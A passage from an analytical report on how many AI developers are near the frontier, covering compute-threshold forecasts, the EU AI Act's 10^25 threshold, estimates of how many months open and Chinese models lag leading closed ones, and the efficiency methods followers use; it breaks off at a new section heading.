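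Nine is a minimum, because several serious companies have no recent score on a comparable scale. The most famous is DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro scored about as well in April 2026 as OpenAI's GPT-5 had in August 2025. That would put DeepSeek about 16 months behind by December 2026 if it had released nothing since, but its newer versions may bring it within twelve months. ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Meituan also have their own models. In autumn 2025, Artificial Analysis' *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025) put more than a dozen companies, most of them Chinese, "mere months" behind the top four. The true number within twelve months is probably between ten and twenty.

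The ranking of companies also changes with the task. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Meta's Muse Wonder passed 6 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8 per cent. Kimi K3, third in the world on the general index in July, passed none. A customer who needs tax advice would therefore count different companies as capable than one who needs programming.

### Three American contenders and a crowd of Chinese ones

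In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, a commentary in Fortune, Gul (2026) names seven American companies that make their own models, including the three competing for first place. The seven are OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which started as AI companies, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, which started in other businesses.

Gul sees dozens of companies in China with competitive models and names 15. Their origins vary much more than those of the American companies, nearly all of which were funded by venture capital or developed inside a technology giant. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. Xiaomi, which makes more than a hundred kinds of product, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many companies' models. Meituan, a food-delivery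 company, trained LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips alone and released it in June 2026. By the end of the month, it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter.

Gul argues that this helps China because other companies can take over if one or two fail, and because foreign competitors cannot easily guess where the next good model will come from. Different companies may also lead in different areas, as ByteDance has done in video with Seedance, without any of them beating American companies at everything.

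Sales on OpenRouter are weak evidence that a company is near the frontier, though, because buyers there also care about price. Only three of the 15 Chinese companies that Gul names are in the table above. The others may belong there, but having their own model families does not prove it. Their histories do show that a company with money and engineers from another business can enter the field quickly. At the rental prices used earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $22 million, which a large food-delivery company can afford.

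Very few entrants come from outside the United States and China. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, which compares models on office tasks, covered 16 makers in June 2026. Seven were American and six Chinese. The other three were Mistral from France, Upstage from South Korea and the Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. Mistral released its Large 4 model this year, but no dated comparison places it within twelve months of the frontier.

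Some of these countries have goals other than building a leading model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The consortium wanted a model that the country could own and inspect.

### Models above a line in computing power

Governments often cannot wait for test results, so they usually rely on training compute, which they can measure before a model comes out. Researchers have used training compute to forecast how many models there will be.

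By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that might have. The 33 came from 12 developers. Seven of the developers were American, three were Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai), and the other two were Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of the 33 models.

The largest training run was for xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Only six models with a published estimate, including Grok 3, had used at least a tenth of that. They came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, five of the twelve companies that had passed the fixed level.

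Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects both numbers to 2030. The calculation starts with the largest training run of each year:

largest run = spending on chips × operations per second per dollar × length of the run

In the median scenario, spending roughly triples each year, chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar as the year before, and training runs last about 13 per cent longer. Together, these changes multiply the computation used in the largest run by between four and five each year. Epoch AI uses a figure of 4.6.

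Epoch AI forecasts the other models using two further assumptions. It assumes that the spread of model sizes will stay similar to what it has been since 2010, with a few models each year close to the largest run and many far smaller. It also estimates how many notable models developers will publish each year. A model is notable if, for example, it was the best of its kind when it came out, cost a lot to train or has a very large number of users. Epoch AI then draws that many models at random from the spread and counts those above the line.

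| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the chips for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The last row grows so quickly because the threshold is fixed. If the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year from Grok 3's level, it would reach nearly 10^30 operations by the start of 2030, and a model could pass the threshold with less than a thousandth of that. Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $220 million at the earlier rental prices, and would cost about $100 million in three years if chips keep improving by 1.3 times a year.

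Epoch AI's projection takes the number of models near the largest training run as an input. Epoch AI got 11 by extending a historical trend that it calls weak, and 3 by taking the median of past years. For the aggressive scenario, it assumed that 18 per cent of all notable models would be near the largest run. The projection is therefore good evidence that many models will pass a fixed level, but not evidence about whether many companies will stay near the front.

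Epoch AI also checked whether the world could supply enough electricity. Training all the models in the aggressive scenario would take about 700 gigawatts in 2030, while most forecasts for all uses of AI are around 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI calls building that much capacity plausible but unlikely, so the scenario's figure of 528 is best treated as an upper limit. But the counts leave out models that are not notable, and far below the frontier there can be four times as many models as the projection includes.

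### Why the number near the largest run stays steady

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) bases its forecasts on the total computing power used for AI, which it projects will grow 4.1-fold a year. It assumes that 30 to 40 per cent of this computing power goes on training models for release, and divides that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

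| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 operations by the end of the year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Models above 10^26 by the end of the year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within tenfold of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows rise faster every year, while the third hardly changes. Kumar and Manning found that each tenfold step up in model size gets about ten times as much of the total computing power. In a simplified version of their model, this gives

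models within tenfold of the largest ≈ 2.3 ÷ largest run's share of all training compute

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. The total amount of computing power does not appear. If it quadruples and the largest run quadruples too, there are just as many models near the top as before.

The number of models near the top then depends on how large a share the biggest run takes. Kumar and Manning let it vary from about 5 to 50 per cent, with a middle value of 16, which gives about 14 models (2.3 ÷ 0.16). A share of 5 per cent would give 46, and 50 per cent about 5. They based the range on past years, when the share varied widely, and leaned towards lower values because they expected more developers to train very large models. Like Epoch AI, they assumed how concentrated the industry would be.

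Kumar and Manning's figure of 14 to 16 models a year is close to Epoch AI's 11, but the two are not independent because both teams used the same database. Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within their 90 per cent ranges. Those ranges were very wide for models trained with nearly as much compute as the largest run. In 2021, for example, the range was 5 to 34 and the actual count was 19.

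### The forecasts so far

The forecasts for the lower threshold look about right. By about the middle of 2025, 33 models were above 10^25, which was already the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that people expected tens of models to pass the same threshold in the coming months. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 32 models will pass it during 2026.

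The forecast for the higher threshold is harder to check. Epoch AI expected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. It estimates that Grok 3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 exceed that threshold. There may be many more, because its data have no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) confirms that the leading companies are disclosing less than before.

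Even when figures exist, they can differ widely. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the higher threshold. Mertens and colleagues used a figure about 60 times as large.

The largest publicly known training run has also fallen behind the forecast. At a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year from Grok 3, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 operations by September 2026. The largest run Epoch AI knew of then was still Grok 4's, at a tenth of that size, though the leaders may have kept bigger runs secret. If the leaders did stop increasing the size of their runs, a company would need only about 5 × 10^25 operations to be within tenfold of the largest, at a cost of about $110 million in rented chips. More companies could then stay near the top than either forecast suggests.

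### From models to companies

Epoch AI's list had 2.75 models for every developer, so a forecast of 165 models would mean 60 companies. At that ratio, Kumar and Manning's range for 2028 gives 37 to 111 companies with models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's three scenarios give 22, 85 and 192 companies with models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

These numbers are almost certainly too high as counts of companies, because they include every model since the first one passed 10^25, and the leading companies release new ones every year. If the average company had six models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, the median of 165 would come from about 28 companies, and some of those would no longer be competing. Inflection AI, which stopped competing in 2024, still accounts for two models on Epoch AI's list.

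The forecasts for models near the largest training run cover a single year. If each company trains one or two such models a year, Epoch AI's scenarios imply 2 to 3, 6 to 11, or 28 to 56 companies, and Kumar and Manning's medians imply 7 to 16. The lowest figures would fit the view that only a few companies can stay in front, and the highest would mean that the leaders had lost most of their advantage in computing power.

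Counting companies by compute still gives a different list from counting them by results. Aramco's Metabrain passed 10^25 operations, but Aramco was not among the 16 makers on the office-task leaderboard. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations and scored about as well on the Epoch Capabilities Index as Grok 4, which was six months older and used about 86 times as much compute.

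### Laws with a fixed threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's maker then has to test it, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Biden administration's withdrawn export rule used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

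The EU's threshold covered a handful of models when the EU set it. If the forecasts are right, it will cover well over a hundred by the end of 2028. The number under European supervision could be lower, because the Act does not apply to a model available only in China, for example, or higher, because it may apply to a company that substantially changes someone else's model. The Commission can change the threshold. Experts and some EU governments have urged it to do so, but as of April it had made no commitment, according to Bertuzzi.

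Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could hire more supervisors and ask less of the makers of less risky models, or exclude some models altogether. A threshold set at a tenth of the size of the largest training run would exclude smaller models automatically and keep the number of new models covered at around 15 a year. This would suit a regulator that wants to watch the leading companies, but the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which those companies no longer publish.

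A rising threshold also makes little sense if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping someone make a weapon. That ability does not become safer when the leading companies build more capable models, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reproduce it, so a rule aimed at it would need a falling threshold. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithms improve 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023. At those rates, an equally good model three years later would take between 1.4 × 10^23 and 3.6 × 10^24, and the EU's presumption would not apply to it.

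Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations, both fall below the European threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities, but it has to make the case for each model individually. The number of companies releasing such models is growing.

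## How far the followers are behind

The number of companies counted as capable depends on how far each one is behind the frontier, and estimates of that distance can differ tenfold for a single model. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, the company compared it with American models that were three weeks to two months old. In a British government test, it performed about as well as an American model that was almost seven months old. Such estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests and partly because people define the gap differently.

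### Points and months

Press reports often give the gap in score between models on the same day, rather than the lag in time. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6 per cent behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 per cent, which sounds as if Chinese companies had almost caught up.

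How much time a gap in score represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving:

lag ≈ gap in score ÷ points the frontier gains per month

Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for a record length of time. DeepSeek-V2 came out about 14 months after GPT-4 and scored 125 against GPT-4's 126, which Epoch AI counts as a tie. Days later, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which scored 128. DeepSeek's model was then less than 3 per cent below the frontier but more than a year behind it. In December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 8 per cent below the frontier on a different scale but only three months behind it.

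A follower can stay the same number of months behind the frontier while the gap in ability grows, because the frontier has moved faster since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI measures the current pace at 14 points a year on the ECI, or one point about every 26 days. At that pace, a four-month lag is almost five points, compared with two points at the slower pace of non-reasoning models.

Scores also bunch together near the top of a test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on a set of graduate-level science questions. It answered 90 per cent correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 96 per cent. DeepSeek's model scored only six points lower but made two and a half times as many mistakes.

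CAISI deals with this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so DeepSeek's model should succeed about 7 per cent of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 completes half the time.

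### How a lag changes between releases

For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a public closed model first scored at least as high on the Progress Index to when the open model's weights were released. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3.

A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out at the end of July. By the time Moonshot released its next model, about 100 days later, K3 was more than six months behind. The new model cut the company's lag to 64 days. Between the two releases, Moonshot was almost five months behind on average, so figures from release days make a follower look closer than it usually is.

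A lag measured this way also leaves out the levels that a follower skips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 roughly matched GPT-5.5, released in April, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic released Fable 5 between those two, on June 9, and Moonshot took 148 days to pass it. That is more than twice the 64-day lag measured between Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 148 days is the more relevant figure for a company worried about how long its newest model will stay ahead.

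That company wants to know the forward-looking lag, the time until followers reach today's frontier, which requires a forecast. In July 2026 the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 extended the trend in Moonshot's ECI scores in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The blogger projected that Moonshot would reach the estimated level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late December, between eight and nine months after Anthropic announced the model, with a range of November 7 to February 22. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index three days before that range began. Fable 5 has nearly the same ECI score as Mythos Preview, but a follower can rank differently on another index.

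### Different answers for the same model

GLM-5.2 is useful for comparing methods because several groups tested it. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb (2026), takes the model's score from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) from the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses four tests of work that people now give to AI agents, including programming and online research. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers hacking, software, science and mathematics. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking, using 70 short tasks and simulated networks on which an attack takes many steps.

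| Comparison by | Tests | GLM-5.2 was about level with | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Programming | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 0.6–2.0 months |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | All hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Work for agents | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
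| CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

Independent estimates of the lag range from three to seven months. The developer's own estimate is the shortest, and the tests with the longest tasks give the longest estimate.

Kimi K3 got similarly mixed results a month later. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at programming the visible parts of websites. scaling01 estimated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index, but it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. In advanced mathematics, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

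scaling01 prefers the ECI because it takes account of how difficult each test is. Agents' tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index. The two scales also imply different futures. If current trends continue, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 and never do on the ECI. The Intelligence Index cannot exceed 100, so the leaders' gains on it have to slow down eventually. The ECI has no such limit.

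### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of statistical method can change the estimated lag by months. In October 2025 Epoch AI measured the time between closed and open-weight models reaching each level of the ECI. It found an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it compared the best open-weight model on each day of the year so far with the earlier record of closed models, and found an average lag of four months.

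Both estimates count a statistical tie as catching up. For the later one, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Six or seven months is therefore the better estimate of the usual lag on the ECI in early 2026, and four months is the minimum consistent with the data.

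A larger problem is that companies can prepare their models for public tests. If a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can repeat the answers from memory. A company can also train its model on tasks that closely resemble the test but don't copy it. Across 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026, open-weight models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on those with unpublished questions. These figures come from about 110 cases in which an open model first reached a score that a closed model had reached earlier, including score levels that a new model skipped.

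CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 was about two months old when DeepSeek released the model.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
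| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Partly private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Translating programs into another language (PortBench) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but was 16 or 17 points behind on the two tests that were not fully public. Overall, CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek had published results that made the model look only two months behind. Its technical paper gave a longer lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

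CAISI has an interest in the result, since it calls itself a key element in the effort to advance American leadership in AI. But it chose its tests before seeing the scores, and it ran the model on chips it rented itself, after checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results. That check matters because testers who keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Some private tests also favour the leaders. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that outsiders could not see.

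DeepSeek's model also did badly on the public hacking challenges, so the secrecy of test questions does not fully explain the gap. These challenges are much harder than the school mathematics, on which every leading model now scores above 90 per cent. Followers tend to look close to the leaders on easy tests and further behind on hard ones, whether or not the questions are public.

The lag was also longer on long tasks. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven behind on the long attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, and on the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier for hacking even when it was new. A small difference in errors per step adds up over a long task. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few and cannot tell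 whether a model got stuck from poor hacking skill or poor planning. It also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lags could be slightly shorter.

Followers also differ from one another on long attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in the joint British and American test, GLM-5.2 got an average of six fewer steps into a simulated network attack than Kimi K3. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

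Newer tests from Epoch AI also show longer lags than its general index. *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on judging from photographs how to assemble furniture, and a lag of six to seven months in October on hacking. Few companies are likely to have trained their models for the furniture test.

### Catch-up times by generation

The table gives the time from the release of a leading closed model to the release of an open-weight model that matched it. Where methods produce different results, it gives a shorter and a longer estimate. Some lags are calculated from the release dates of the models each source compares.

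| Leader's model | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 months: DeepSeek-V2 (Epoch AI) | – |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2.3 months: Llama 3.1 405B (Raschka) | 7.5 months: DeepSeek-V3 (Cloutier and colleagues) |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 4.3 months: DeepSeek-R1 (Raschka) | 8.5 months: R1's May 2025 update (Cloutier and colleagues) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months: DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | – |
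| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.8 months: Kimi K2.6 (Cloutier and colleagues) | 6.7 months: GLM-5.2 (UK AISI) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6.1 months: GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | – |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 3.1 months: Kimi K3 (Raschka) | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 1.6 months: Kimi K3 (Cloutier and colleagues) | 4.9 months: Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 2.1 months: Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | – |

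Followers took much longer to match GPT-4 than to match any later model. For later models, the lag ranges from about two months to eight and a half, and it varies more by test than by year.

The lags for 2026 look shorter partly because the table includes only levels that a follower has already reached. It leaves out Fable 5.2's level, for example, and a model released in June cannot show a lag of eight months by December. The short lags also come from general indexes and from the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on those tests, but the SemiAnalysis team still preferred Fable 5 for its own daily work. On the ECI, Kimi K3 had not even matched GPT-5.5.

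Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open models catch up with the first leading model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning era and 4.8 or 6 months in the agent era, depending on which leading model they are compared with. The halving implies about 17 months for early scaling.

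This result depends heavily on which models they compare. For the early era, they date the catch-up to July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo. But on the Progress Index, that Llama model was only 71 days behind GPT-4o, which was much stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on the ECI it was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time. For reasoning, they count R1's May 2025 update as the catch-up. By Raschka's method, the original R1 had already caught up four months earlier, which makes the lag 4.3 months, no longer than the figures for agents.

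The leaders have also released models more often. The average interval between their releases fell from 213 days in the early era to 120 in the reasoning era and 51 in the agent era. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals puts followers about 2.4 releases behind in the early era, 2.2 in the reasoning era and 2.9 to 3.7 in the agent era. By this count the followers have not come closer, though each release may now bring a smaller improvement.

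Other series disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI measured open models' lag in hacking at 6 to 10 months from January to September 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. This is a real narrowing, but on only one set of private tests. Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months in October 2026 suggests that the narrowing did not continue. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and then grew until the spring of 2026. The evidence supports one large drop between GPT-4 and mid-2024 but does not establish a trend since then.

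### Open, Chinese and second-rank models

People often use the same figure for three lags: open models behind closed ones, China behind the United States, and other closed models behind those of the top three companies. The first two have been nearly the same since 2025 because the best open models have been Chinese and Chinese companies' closed models have been no better. On April 20, 2026, Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the ECI, and Alibaba released a preview of its closed Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2. Kimi's score was between those of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, so open models and China were both five to eight months behind.

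Open models and Chinese models have not always lagged by the same amount. Before the American model Llama 3.1 405B came out, the best Chinese open models were considerably further behind than the best open models overall. The two lags could differ again if Chinese companies stop publishing their best weights, because open models would then fall further behind even if China kept pace.

The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is now about six months behind, and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three. The lag of open models in general is therefore about three months, half of Ergo's.

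Second-rank closed companies can be closer to the front than either. Meta's Muse Spark came out on April 8, 2026 with an ECI score of 155.1, just below the 155.3 of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. The leaders also sometimes trail each other. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released on April 16, scored slightly lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released eight weeks before. The margins of error are several points wide, so these small differences do not give a reliable order, but they show that a public lag of two months is normal even among companies competing for first place.

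### What unreleased models hide

When it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic already had Mythos Preview, with an estimated ECI score of 161 to Opus 4.7's 156. Every lag in the tables above starts from the day the public or selected customers could use a model. The time between two companies developing the same ability is

lag in development = lag in release dates + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time from having the finished model to releasing it. If both companies wait equally long, the delays cancel out. If the leader waits longer, the public figures understate its lead.

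Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days, or about seven months, to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. DeepSeek-V2 came out 14 months after GPT-4's release, so DeepSeek was about 21 months behind in development, minus however long it held its own model before release. The public lag in reaching Fable 5's level was at most 148 days. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February 24, according to scaling01, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 253 days after that date. If the two Anthropic models were about equally good, Moonshot was up to eight months behind in development, compared with up to five months in public releases.

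These two cases suggest that secrecy makes the lead look smaller than it is, but does not create a false impression that the lead has shrunk since GPT-4. Two cases are limited evidence, though, and the followers' delays are unknown. scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing in America adds about a month to the lag.

A withheld model doesn't affect a follower's backward-looking lag until the follower reaches that model's level. Mythos Preview, for example, made no difference to the lag of Kimi K3, which was well below it. But a withheld model increases the gap in score as soon as the leader finishes it, along with the time followers will need to close that gap. A government that relied on public lags would therefore learn how far behind the followers had been only after they caught up.

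### A better test

To settle how far behind the followers are, one independent group would have to write new tasks, keep them secret, and run every important model on them, including older closed models, with the same tools and the same limit on computing power. The tasks would have to be hard enough that the best model fails many of them, and they should take a human anywhere from minutes to weeks. The group would need hundreds of tasks, because a small set leaves a wide margin of error. CAISI's first estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability, for example, was based on a single test with 41 tasks.

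CAISI has private tests in several subjects and commits to its choice of tests in advance, but it has evaluated only a few followers. UK AISI has tested leading models since 2023, but its published comparison with followers covers only hacking. Neither publishes when a leading company first had a model at a given level. Leading companies could report that date and the model's score to a testing agency in confidence, and the agency could publish both once a follower had caught up.

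Such a test would also show why the present figures disagree. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on new, long and secret tasks, the two-month lag on public tests would be right. If it matched September's models on the short tasks but only April's on the long ones, task length would explain much of the disagreement. If it matched only April's models on both, the likeliest explanation would be that its makers had prepared for the public tests.

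## How companies with less computing power keep up

Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, more than ten times the combined spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, based on the rates in their listing documents. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with less computing power stay close to the leaders. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. With fixed budgets, a tenfold difference in spending would by itself produce a lag of 1.7 years.

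Part of the puzzle disappears once growing budgets come into the calculation. A follower that is six months behind only has to match what the leader could build six months ago, when the leader had less money and everyone had worse chips and methods. If the follower's budget stays at a tenth of the leader's while both grow, the advantage it still needs is roughly

extra efficiency needed = ratio of budgets ÷ (yearly growth in compute efficiency × yearly growth in budgets)^(lag in years)

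Compute efficiency grows about 3.9-fold a year and Anthropic's spending about fourfold, for combined growth of 15.6-fold a year. At that rate, a follower that spends a tenth as much and has no special advantage would be ten months behind. To be only six months behind, it would have to get 10 ÷ 15.6^0.5 ≈ 2.5 times as much out of each dollar as the leader does. A seven-month lag requires a factor of 2, and a four-month lag a factor of 4. These rough figures assume that followers get better methods as soon as the leaders do. On this estimate, followers would need an advantage of two to four times, much less than the tenfold gap in spending.

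Only something that helps followers more than leaders can supply it. Epoch AI applies this test to each possible explanation.

### Inventing cheaper methods

DeepSeek has developed two well-known ways to save computing power. One changes attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. For every earlier token, the model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, and uses them each time it produces a new token. In a long conversation, these lists fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead stores one compressed list per token and computes the keys and values from it, so each chip can handle longer texts or more customers.

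The other, group relative policy optimisation, makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The usual method trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well the first will do on a problem. DeepSeek has the model answer the same problem several times and compares the answers with one another:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

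Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. DeepSeek does not have to train or store the second model.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a more recent example. It has 2.78 trillion parameters, most of them in 896 groups known as experts. The model uses about 16 of these groups for each token, so only 104 billion parameters, less than 4 per cent, are active at a time. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* credits Moonshot with an improvement of almost 2.5 times in training efficiency. Moonshot made attention more efficient on long texts, reduced the traffic between chips and changed how information passes through the model's layers. It also wrote software that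 decides whether to keep each intermediate result on the chip, move it to ordinary memory, compress it, or discard it and recalculate it later. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Moonshot has trained a reasoning model to work with four-bit numbers, which take up a quarter of the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

A shortage of chips gives companies a reason to look for savings like these. Epoch AI also suggests that followers can afford to try riskier ideas, since a failed training run costs a leader many times more. But leaders can run far more experiments, and some inventions, such as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, save more computing power the larger the model is. Leaders also pay better. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for lower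 prices in China, Epoch AI puts DeepSeek's pay at about half the leaders' level. Google and OpenAI produced the Transformer-based language model, the scaling laws and the reasoning model. Epoch AI concludes that followers probably do not invent faster than leaders, and may well be slower.

DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods, so the leaders can use them too. Some of the methods mainly make up for a shortage of the newest hardware. Wallstreetcn guesses that Moonshot had thousands of older Nvidia chips but few of the newest systems, which link dozens of chips so closely that they work almost as one. A company that owns those systems has less need for methods that reduce traffic between chips. Moonshot's 2.5-fold improvement therefore doesn't give it a 2.5-fold advantage over Anthropic, whose own methods improved over the same period.

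### Copying reasoning models

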